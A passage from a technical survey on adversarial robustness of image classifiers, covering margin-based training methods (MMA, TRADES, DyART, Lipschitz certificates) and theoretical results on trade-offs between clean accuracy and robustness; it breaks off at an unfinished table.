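Residual connections make a network non-homogeneous, as do offsets beyond the first layer. Some results cover non-homogeneous networks, but the implicit bias of architectures such as ResNets was still poorly understood when Vardi wrote in 2022. In Lyu and Li's experiments, the margin also grew in networks with offsets in every layer, though they had no proof for this case. The bias also depends on how fast the loss falls at large margins. Cross-entropy falls exponentially, and losses that fall more slowly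 have a different bias.

If a linear classifier cannot separate the classes, there is no positive margin to maximise. In the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions, the slope of a linear score at τ = 1 settles near 2 with enough data, instead of growing indefinitely. A large network can usually fit such a training set, including any wrong labels. It then behaves like a hard-margin machine, so a single outlier can bring the boundary close to correctly labelled points, as in the earlier five-point example.

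## Training that pushes the decision boundary away from the data

Cross-entropy training can enlarge the parameter-space margin while leaving the boundary close to the data, so several methods include the distance to the boundary in the loss. For a linear score, this distance is the output margin divided by ‖w‖, but for a deep network it has no formula, and finding it requires a search. Researchers have trained on substitutes: an estimate from the slope at the example, the distance to a boundary point found by an attack, or a lower bound from a Lipschitz constant.

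### Estimating the distance from the slope

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replaced each score near an example x by its tangent. For the true class y and a rival i, the tangents tie when

f_y(x) + δ·∇f_y(x) = f_i(x) + δ·∇f_i(x).

Writing a for the difference of the two gradients, this means that δ·a must equal −(f_y(x) − f_i(x)). Since δ·a can be no larger in size than ‖δ‖·‖a‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm, and the best direction reaches that limit, the shortest solution has length

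(f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖*.

The loss is a hinge on this linearised distance, max(0, γ − distance), where γ is the target distance. A misclassified example has a negative distance, so its loss is larger than γ. For linear scores the linearised distance is exact, and maximising the smallest distance over the training examples gives the support vector machine.

The exact gradient of this loss involves second derivatives. To save memory, Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant during each update and recomputed it for the next one, which made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. However, this shortcut changes the objective of each update. Doubling every score leaves the true ratio unchanged, but with the denominator held fixed, the gradient still pushes towards larger scores.

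The estimate can also be badly wrong, because it uses only the slope at the example. The score tanh(kx) has its boundary at 0 for every k, so the point x = 0.3 is always 0.3 from the boundary. The linearised distance there is 0.32 for k = 1 but 10.1 for k = 10, because the steeper function has levelled off by that point. A network can therefore reduce the loss by flattening its score around the training examples without moving the boundary.

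The plain and offset networks from the previous section show the same problem in 3,072 dimensions. In the plain network, the neurons that an attacker can switch on sit exactly at their threshold, where common software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero. The linearised distance to the boundary is therefore 55, although the true distance is only 1.4. For the offset network, the linearised distance of 27.7 is correct, so the fragile plain network would appear twice as robust as the offset one.

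This training barely reduced clean accuracy. The margin and cross-entropy networks both reached 99.4% on MNIST, about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The evidence for robustness is weaker. The main attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and an iterated version of it. Under FGSM on ImageNet with ε = 0.1, the margin network had 44% accuracy and the cross-entropy network 33%. The cross-entropy network had no defence, so its 33% accuracy suggests that the attack was weak.

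### Finding the boundary and moving it

An exact gradient of the distance does exist if we know the nearest boundary point x̂. Suppose an update to the weights raises the output margin at x̂ from zero to a small value m. The boundary has now moved past x̂, and a perturbation must go farther to reach it. At the nearest point the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle, so the output margin falls along that line at the full slope, and the distance grows by about

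m / (slope of the output margin at x̂).

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, built a method called max-margin adversarial training on this relation. For each correctly classified example it works as follows:

- Attack the example by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed distance whenever a step leaves it. The allowed distance is the one at which the previous search found the boundary.
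- Search along the line from the example through the attacked image for the point where the true class ties with its rivals.
- If this point is closer than a cap d_max, add it to the batch with the example's true label.
- Take a gradient step that lowers the cross-entropy, with a weight of one third on the original examples and two thirds on the boundary points.

Misclassified examples contribute only ordinary cross-entropy. For correctly classified examples, the underlying objective is the sum of max(0, d_max − distance), a hinge loss on the input-space distance to the decision boundary. Without the cap at d_max, training could keep enlarging margins that are already wide.

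To get a smoother boundary, Ding and colleagues replaced the highest rival score with log Σ exp(f_k(x)) over the rivals k, which is never smaller than that score. The smoothed boundary therefore lies at or inside the true one. The true class has a probability of exactly one half everywhere on the smoothed boundary, so the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the output margin has the same size at every point there. The exact gradient would also divide by the slope at each point, but the method omits this factor.

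The original examples stay in the loss because, when Ding and colleagues trained without them, the loss became so flat around each image that it was hard to find the boundary with PGD.

They proved that if an example's nearest boundary point is unique, a small enough step that lowers the loss at that point increases the example's margin. The proof does not guarantee that PGD finds the nearest point, and an update for a whole batch can still reduce some margins, so the method gives no certificates.

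### Adversarial training at a fixed size

Ordinary adversarial training, in the form Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, uses the same attack with one perturbation size ε for all examples. It minimises the largest loss within ε of each training image. Ding and colleagues showed that this does not necessarily move the decision boundary away from the data.

Suppose ε = 2 and the output margin at distance δ along the attack direction is 1 − δ, so the decision boundary is at distance 1. The worst output margin within ε is then −1. If an update changes the function to 0.5 − 0.6δ, the worst output margin improves to −0.7, but the boundary moves in to about 0.83. The update has increased the distance at which the output margin reaches −1 from 2 to 2.5. That distance is only an upper bound on the input margin, so it can rise while the input margin falls.

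When ε is smaller than the margin, the same argument applies to a lower bound on the margin. An update that reduces the worst loss increases the distance at which the output margin falls to some positive value. The input margin may still shrink, but the example stays robust at ε. For instance, with ε = 1, the input margin shrinks from 2 to 1.6 if the output margin at distance δ changes from 1 − 0.5δ to 1.6 − δ. Ding and colleagues' theorem shows only that a successful update does not lower these bounds, although they say that adversarial training "maximizes" them.

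To test the argument, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary for 500 CIFAR-10 training images. The share of images within 0.05 of the boundary was 37.8% after training with a fixed Euclidean ε of 2.5 and 20.4% after max-margin training with a cap of 3.0. The distances came from an attack, which can overestimate them, so both true shares could be higher. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent under a large combination of PGD attacks that change each pixel value by up to the stated amount.

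| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed ε = 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| Fixed ε = 24/255 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| ε raised gradually to 24/255 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 23.8 |
| Max-margin, cap 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Max-margin, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 |

Training failed completely with a fixed ε of 24/255, but raising ε from zero over 50 epochs prevented this, as the argument about bounds predicts. Max-margin training was much less sensitive to its cap. Even with a cap of 32/255, a distance at which hardly any image was robust, its clean accuracy was less than a point below that of training with a fixed ε of 8/255. The main gain was at 16/255, and the two methods were almost equal at 8/255.

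### TRADES puts a price on the boundary distance

An attack of size ε succeeds on an example if the classifier already gets it wrong, or gets it right but has its boundary within ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = error on clean data + share of correct examples within ε of the boundary.

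Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. For several classes the loss on an example is

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of cross-entropy(f(x), f(x′)).

The factor β (written 1/λ in the paper) sets the weight on robustness. The second term compares the predictions at x and x′ and does not use the label. It penalises fast changes of the output near the data, much as a local Lipschitz penalty would. A network that gives every input the same confident answer also makes this term close to zero, so the first term is needed to train the network to predict the correct label.

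For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this kind is an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible clean error. No better bound of this form holds for all data distributions. The multi-class version is a heuristic, and training only approximates the maximum over perturbations, using ten PGD steps, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low robust error on CIFAR-10.

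In their experiments with an 18-layer ResNet and a perturbation size of 0.031 (about 8/255), β moved the network along a clear trade-off:

| β | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 91.3 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Accuracy under PGD (%) | 26.5 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 50.6 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robustness by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robustness by another 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the same range of β.

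With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Madry and colleagues' network. The same architecture without a defence was 95.3% accurate on clean images, so TRADES lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points. These were leading results in 2019. When Ding and colleagues ran their larger set of attacks on the published TRADES network, its accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 52.9%, almost 4 points below the original figure for nearly the same size.

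### The boundary moves both ways

All these methods update one set of weights for many examples at once, so an update that moves the boundary away from one example can move it towards another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They define the boundary's speed relative to an example as the rate at which that example's input margin changes during training. By the relation above, this speed is the rate at which the output margin rises at the nearest boundary point, divided by the slope there.

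The researchers took two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% accuracy under attack, and applied a single step of adversarial training to each. Among the correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update was computed from those same images. Their search can be relied on to find only a locally nearest boundary point, but the formula also holds there. The experiment covers one batch and one step per network, so it does not show whether the boundary keeps moving towards the same images over a whole training run.

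Their own method, DyART, adds a penalty on small margins to the cross-entropy loss. The penalty is exp(−αR)/α for a margin R below a cut-off r₀ and zero above it. Below the cut-off, its gradient with respect to R has magnitude exp(−αR), so smaller margins have more influence on training. DyART uses a smoothed boundary, as Ding and colleagues do, but keeps the division by the slope. In the same one-step test on the non-robust network, among images within 4/255 of the boundary, DyART reduced the share losing margin from 29.2% to 15.3%.

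Xu, Sun and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to prioritising small margins. But with their CIFAR-10 settings (α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255), an example at the cut-off still gets 83% as much weight as one at the boundary. This priority is mild, so the cut-off and the division by the slope may matter more.

The comparison used one architecture and tested the methods with AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced this test, which combines four attacks: two automatic versions of PGD, one that looks for the nearest boundary point, and one that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

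| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| Max-margin training | 83.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 20.8 |

At 8/255, DyART is 1.5 points more robust than adversarial training at nearly the same clean accuracy. Results vary by about 0.2 points between runs, so the gain is small but probably real. Max-margin training is 9 points below adversarial training here, although the two were level in Ding and colleagues' own comparison. The later study used a different network, early stopping, averaged weights and other attacks, any of which could explain the difference. Still, the result means that targeting the input margin is not enough to beat a fixed ε.

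Adding data helped far more than improving the loss. When Xu, Sun and colleagues added synthetic training images, the DyART network's clean accuracy rose to 93.7% and its accuracy at 8/255 rose to 63.9%. The limited training set therefore accounts for much of the clean accuracy that these methods lose on CIFAR-10.

### Training on a certified distance

An attack can only overestimate the distance to the boundary. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, trained on a lower bound instead, which joins margin maximisation to Lipschitz bounding. For each rival i, let L_yi be a Lipschitz constant of the difference f_y − f_i. No perturbation shorter than

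R_cert(x) = min over i of (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / L_yi

can change the class. Elsayed and colleagues' estimate has the same numerator, but it divides by the slope at the example, whereas this one divides by a bound on the slope anywhere. The training loss is

cross-entropy + λ · g(R_cert(x)),

where g is a decreasing function and the second term applies only to correctly classified examples. A smooth approximation replaces the minimum, so every rival contributes to the gradient. Training needs no inner attack.

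L_yi bounds only how fast the difference between the scores for classes y and i can change. It is never more than √2·L, the divisor in Tsuzuku and colleagues' certificate, and can be much less if the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

To compute a tighter bound on the slope, Fazlyab and colleagues split each activation into a linear part and a remainder. A ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the second half has a Lipschitz constant of only ½. For two weight matrices W and G with a ReLU in between, this gives

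L ≤ ½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖.

The product GW includes any cancellation between the layers, which the usual bound ‖G‖·‖W‖ ignores. In the earlier example, where one layer multiplied the two coordinates by 2 and 0.5 and the next by 0.5 and 2, the true constant was 1, the usual bound was 4, and the new bound is ½ + 2 = 2.5. They proved that their bound is never larger than the product of the layers' constants, and extended it to any number of layers. In their CIFAR-10 network, both improvements together reduced the average divisor from 140 (√2 times the usual bound) to 11.3, so the certificates grew about twelvefold without any change to the network.

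The next table compares their results with those of an undefended network and the best of several similar-sized alternatives, a method by Huang and colleagues (2021) that uses local Lipschitz bounds. The radii are Euclidean, and all values are percentages.

| | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST at 1.58: undefended | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
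| Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10 at 36/255: undefended | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255: undefended | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 36.9 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
| Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

On MNIST, certified accuracy rose by almost 8 points with no loss of clean accuracy relative to the rival. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points and was almost 13 points below that of the undefended network. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Fazlyab and colleagues' result was, by their own figures, more than 5 points behind the best in certified accuracy and 13 points behind in clean accuracy, although they describe it as on par.

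A theorem justifies the certificates, but the program estimates matrix norms by power iteration, and these estimates can be slightly too low. The bound is also still global. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD is 25 percentage points higher than certified accuracy, so the method may fail to certify many images that are robust.

### A support vector machine on top of a deep network

A simpler idea is to replace only the last layer of the deep network with a support vector machine. This maximises the margin in the space of features that the network computes, called the embedding. As with kernels, a large margin there protects against changes to the input only if small changes to the image cause small changes to its embedding. If an image's embedding is at distance r from the classifier's boundary and the layers before the support vector machine are together L-Lipschitz, the robustness radius in input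 space is at least r/L.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tested how much each part contributes. They trained small convolutional networks with an ordinary linear last layer, froze the embedding, and then fitted a linear support vector machine and a prototype classifier as alternatives to that layer. The prototype classifier stores one example image per class and picks the class whose prototype is nearest in the embedding. They did this for networks trained with and without an extra Lipschitz loss, which adds random noise to each training image and penalises the network if the embedding moves by more than L times the length of the noise.

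The table shows clean accuracy in per cent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easy classes from ImageNet). The last column gives the average Euclidean size of the perturbation that a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner needed to change the predicted class on MNIST.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Attack length, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 0.91 |
| Support vector | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 | 0.91 |
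| Prototype | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 1.57 |
| Linear, Lipschitz loss | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 | 1.79 |
| Support vector, Lipschitz loss | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 1.79 |
| Prototype, Lipschitz loss | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 2.93 |

On MNIST, the support vector machine was no harder to attack than the linear layer it replaced. The Lipschitz loss roughly doubled the attack length for all three classifiers. Under a PGD attack that changed each pixel value by up to 0.2, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every classifier on an ordinary embedding, but stayed at 53% for the prototype classifier with the Lipschitz loss.

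The results on colour images are less clear. On CIFAR-10 the Lipschitz loss did not change the prototype classifier's average attack length of 0.194. On Imagenette the average length rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs. Under PGD on Imagenette, the support vector machine with the Lipschitz loss was the most robust of the six wherever accuracy was still substantial. Khan and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the Lipschitz loss helps the linear and support vector classifiers beyond MNIST. In their results section they report a clear benefit under small attacks on both colour data sets, but in their discussion they say that the improvement is confined to MNIST.

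They attribute the prototype classifier's advantage to its built-in margin. But with one prototype per class and Euclidean distances, the boundary between any two classes is the flat surface halfway between their prototypes. All three classifiers therefore have flat boundaries in the embedding, where the distance to each boundary can be computed exactly, and the r/L guarantee applies equally to all three. Differences in robustness must come from where the boundaries lie or from how well the attacks work. The FGSM and PGD attacks on the prototype classifier used a different loss from the attacks on the other two.

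In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz loss in the quantity the attack maximised, which made the network look much more robust than it was. Their final tests used a single random start and did not include AutoAttack. They cite Croce and Hein's finding that AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 of 49 defences, eight of them by more than 30 points.

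The Lipschitz loss does not provide a certificate either. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated the limit. Random noise is also a poor test of the steepest direction. If an embedding responded to only one direction among 3,072, random noise would typically move it about 55 times less than a perturbation of the same size along that direction. Enforcing the limit more strictly reduced clean accuracy much more on harder images. When Khan and colleagues raised the weight of the Lipschitz loss from 1 to 100, accuracy fell by 46 points on Imagenette and 11 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.4 on MNIST. Even at the highest weight, 13% of the Imagenette pairs violated the limit.

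## When accuracy and robustness must conflict

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks are often about 10 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. A better training method might recover some of this loss, but not the part that comes from the data, which we can calculate exactly for a fixed set of examples.

If two examples with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can get both right with a robustness radius of ε. Every classifier therefore fails on at least one example from each such pair, so the fewest examples it can fail on is the size of the smallest set that contains at least one from each pair. A nearest-neighbour classifier reaches this minimum if it uses only the examples outside that set. Any two of these with different labels are at least 2ε apart, so it gets them all right with a radius of ε.

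In the earlier five-point example, the points at −3 and −2 are negative and those at −1, 2 and 3 are positive. No pairs conflict up to ε = 0.5. Between 0.5 and 2, every conflicting pair includes the outlier at −1, so a classifier need lose only that point. Above 2, the points at −2 and 2 also conflict, and any classifier loses at least two points. On a data set with separation 2r, accuracy and robustness do not conflict at any radius up to r.

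### Image classes are far apart in every sample

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation of four image collections in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest distances with the perturbation sizes that experiments typically use. The last column gives half the smallest distance between training images.

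| | Typical attack | Training to training | Test to training | Conflict-free radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The exceptions to this pattern are a duplicate with two different labels and one very noisy image in SVHN, and three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. No classifier can be both accurate and robust on all of these images, but they are only a handful among tens of thousands. On the CIFAR-10 training set, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly even under perturbations of up to 27/255, more than three times the usual attack size.

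Yang and colleagues then consider whole classes, meaning all the inputs that can occur, rather than samples from them. If the classes are at least 2r apart, they give class i the score

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

and choose the class with the lowest score. At an input of class y, the true score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. A perturbation of length r changes each score by at most 1, so no rival can drop below the true class. With two classes, this is von Luxburg and Bousquet's difference of distances, with whole classes in place of training examples. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the scores are locally Lipschitz, but the same proof limits their slope to 1/r everywhere. A global Lipschitz bound is therefore no obstacle either.

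They concluded that the trade-off is not inherent and looked for its cause in training. The next table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, under a ten-step PGD attack of size 0.031. The slope is the steepest change in the scores that a search found within the attack radius of each test image, averaged over the images.

| | Clean, training | Clean, test | Attacked, training | Attacked, test | Slope |
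|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 93.8 | 0 | 0 | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9 | 80.7 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 99.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 13.1 |

Yang and colleagues argue that training methods either fail to make the scores smooth enough or fail to generalise. The evidence for poor generalisation is much stronger. An adversarially trained network classified almost all clean training images correctly and withstood the attack on 93.5% of them, but it withstood the attack less than half as often on new images. The slope of the scores explains less, since the network with a gradient penalty had nearly the same slope as the adversarially trained one but half its robust accuracy. The measured slope also depends on the scale of the scores.

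Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% with no loss of clean accuracy. It did not help adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell from 43.5% to 43.1%. All the robust networks remained at least 7 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network.

The argument's weak point is that it generalises from samples to whole classes. In Béthune and colleagues' random-label experiment, nearly all training images with different labels were also well separated, yet no classifier can predict random labels on new images. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two images are far apart, whatever their labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution, but argue that close pairs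 of images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

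- The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature.

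An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, as if the label were the opposite one. Averaging doesn't help, because it cancels independent noise but not a shift in the same direction in every feature. For d = 3,072, the attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.108, compared with noise of size 1. But the attack is large in Euclidean terms, with a length of 2η√d = 6, equal to the distance between the centres of the two classes in the weak features.

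The theorem says that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate in both cases.

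The proof compares positive inputs under attack with clean negative inputs. Their weak features have the same distribution, and their first feature differs only in how often it is +1, which is 95% of the time for attacked positives and 5% for clean negatives. Any given input is therefore at most 19 times as likely to be an attacked positive as a clean negative. Answering "positive" is correct for an attacked positive and wrong for a clean negative, so a classifier's error rate on clean negatives must be at least one nineteenth of its robust accuracy on positives. The same holds with the classes swapped.

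The argument does not depend on the classifier or the training set, so more data or a larger network cannot remove the conflict. The result applies to all classifiers, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) describe it as one about linear classifiers in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*.

Yang and colleagues reply that real images are separated and this distribution is not, because normal distributions extend without limit. But a sample from this distribution would pass their test. For d = 3,072, avoiding conflicts at ε = 0.108 requires a separation of 0.217. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature. We therefore cannot tell from the measured separation of images whether they resemble this distribution.

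Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 5 and 7 apart. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored them. An ordinary classifier trained on only the most strongly correlated pixels was fairly robust. Adding weaker pixels increased its accuracy but reduced its robustness. These results match the prediction, but they cover only linear classifiers on two digits.

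Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when the training set was small, but began to reduce it as the set grew. A conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data distribution would produce this pattern, because a network needs many examples before it can use weak features, and until then ignoring them lowers its accuracy very little.

CIFAR-10 fits the model less well. In the model, the best robust classifier has the same accuracy with and without an attack. The network that Tsipras and colleagues trained against perturbations of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 79.6% and a robust accuracy of 41.9%, so the 38-point gap must have another cause. People easily recognise slightly perturbed photographs, so robust features are probably sufficient for most images. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks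 use brittle features that people ignore. If so, the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy may be limited to the last few points.

### Overlapping classes and wrong labels

When classes overlap, no classifier is perfect, but accuracy and robustness need not conflict. In the earlier example of two equally common classes, normally distributed around 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, a boundary at 0 maximises both clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 0.5.

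If 80% of the examples are positive, accuracy and robustness require different boundaries. The most accurate boundary is at −0.69. An attacker who can move each input by 0.5 in effect moves the class centres to 0.5 and −0.5, and the best boundary for those centres is at −1.39.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at −0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Boundary at −1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% |

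The higher value in each column is the highest any classifier can reach, so this trade-off is a property of the data. It also shrinks quickly as the attack gets smaller. For ε = 0.1, the best robust boundary is at −0.77 and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.04 points.

Morris and colleagues prove that the boundary shifts this way in two-class problems where the difference between the classes' densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the most accurate boundary. If that boundary is smooth, the best robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of it. If it has corners but is still Lipschitz, the distance is at most of order √ε. The two classes are almost equally likely near the most accurate boundary, so moving the boundary slightly causes few extra errors.

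The result assumes classifiers of unlimited flexibility and, in its basic form, unlimited data. The finite-sample version requires a number of examples that grows like ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For d = 3,072 dimensions and ε = 8/255, this is more than 10^6900 examples. The theorem therefore shows that a small attack changes the ideal classifier only a little, but not that anyone can find that classifier from a real data set.

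*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer on data from a mixture of normal distributions. In this setting, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case. That amount can depend on ε, so it may shrink as the attack gets weaker.

When the true classes are well separated, by contrast, random label noise lowers the best achievable accuracy and robust accuracy without forcing a trade-off between them. Suppose someone has flipped 5% of the labels at random. The classifier that follows the true classes agrees with 95% of the labels, with or without a small attack, and no classifier does better on new data. The conflict appears when a network fits the wrong labels in its training set.

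### Too few examples

Even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, learning it may require more data than learning one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes centred at θ and −θ. With d features, θ has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about +1 or −1. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4).

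A single example x with label y is enough to learn an accurate classifier, the linear score with weights w = y·x. The errors in the weights are large, but on a new clean input they mostly cancel. An attacker who can change every feature by ε adds them up instead. If w is the average of y·x over n examples, then:

- the score on a clean input is about d;
- each weight has an error of about σ/√n, and the attacker uses these errors to lower the score by about εσd/√n;
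- the score therefore stays positive only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy therefore grows roughly like √d, whereas one example is enough for clean accuracy. More data does not help in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because the attack is larger than the signal in each weak feature. In Schmidt and colleagues' distribution, ε is at most a quarter of the typical signal, so enough data removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

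The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. In a second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 does not, because changing a feature by less than 1 cannot change its sign. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and rounding their pixels greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was 87% without an attack and 47% under attack.

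Separated classes can be hard to learn even without an attacker. García and Petersen (2025), in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, assume correct labels and suppose that the probability of an input within a distance t of the boundary is at most a constant times t^γ. A larger γ means that fewer inputs lie near the boundary. If the boundary is only known to be Lipschitz, the best possible error rate after n examples shrinks, up to logarithms, like

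n^(−γ / (γ + d − 1)).

For d = 3,072 and γ = 10, halving the error takes about 10^93 times as many examples. For a class of much more regular boundaries, the exponent is close to −γ/(γ + 2), and halving the error at the same γ takes 2.3 times as many. Full separation satisfies the condition for every γ, but the constant becomes enormous if the gap is small. We can therefore infer little from the existence of Yang and colleagues' classifier about how many images a network needs to find it. That number depends mainly on how regular the boundary between real classes is, which nobody has measured for photographs.

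### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that the size of a network can also force a conflict. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n noisy training labels in d dimensions, with an error clearly below the noise level. Then, up to logarithms and a constant factor, its Lipschitz constant is at least

L ≥ √(nd / p).

A function needs about n parameters to fit n labels, but about nd to fit them with a slope that stays bounded as the input dimension d grows.

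The key assumption is isoperimetry: on the data distribution, every function of limited slope stays close to its average, and deviations become exponentially rarer as d grows. Uniform distributions on spheres have this property. The argument for labels chosen at random from +1 and −1 runs as follows:

- Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. By isoperimetry, it cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The rarer of the two has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
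- The chance that it fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
- A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
- This is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The first row of the table gives √(nd/p) for several network sizes p, the first two of which are from Béthune and colleagues' convolutional networks. The second row replaces d with 30, as an illustration, because photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. The third row gives √(n/p), because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) showed that the bound falls to this value without isoperimetry.

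| Parameters | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 10 million | 154 million |
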